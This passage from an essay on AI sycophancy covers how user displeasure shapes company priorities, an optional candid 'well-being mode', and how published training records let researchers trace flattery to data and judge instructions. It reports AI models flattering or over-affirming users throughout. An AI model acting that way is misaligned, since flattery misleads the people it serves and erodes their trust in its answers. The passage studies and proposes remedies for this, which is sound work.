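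Companies do feel this pressure. Mowshowitz reports that most reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were negative, and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promising to prioritise making future models "nice to work with". This need not mean more praise, since many users complained that the model misunderstood what they wanted, but it shows how quickly users' displeasure can become a company's next priority. Anderson and colleagues note that people objected when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became colder.

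Anderson and colleagues would keep their proposed well-being mode optional. They accept that making it the default could feel intrusive or moralising and drive people away. A public adviser could be candid by default with less risk of paternalism, because anyone who dislikes it can go back to ChatGPT. Some of the people who most need correcting would go back, so the advantage is moderate. It also depends on funders not judging the service by satisfaction scores, which a charter could require.

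### Training records that outsiders can inspect

Yang and colleagues could trace flattery through three models only because the developers had published their training recipes. They conclude that prevention has to begin with the selection of data for pretraining and fine-tuning. If a company keeps its data secret, outsiders can't check whether it has done this. They can only test the finished model, which is enough to detect flattery but seldom to find its cause. With Apertus, anyone can read the judge's instructions and propose adding a sentence about flattery.

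Public ownership is neither necessary for such records nor a guarantee of them. None of the three models came from a government. Ai2 made two, and the company Hugging Face made the other. A ministry could keep its training data secret. But public funders can make publication a condition of their money, while a company that publishes its methods may be helping its competitors.

Records also have limits. Apertus's records stop at the models it borrowed from, because nobody outside Alibaba can trace how Qwen learned its preferences. Reading a record rarely proves what caused a behavior, either. To find out whether a sentence in the judge's instructions makes Apertus more candid, someone has to retrain it with that sentence changed, and few outsiders can afford to. The Swiss universities already share their supercomputer with other research projects, so they could set aside time on it for critics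 who want to run that experiment.
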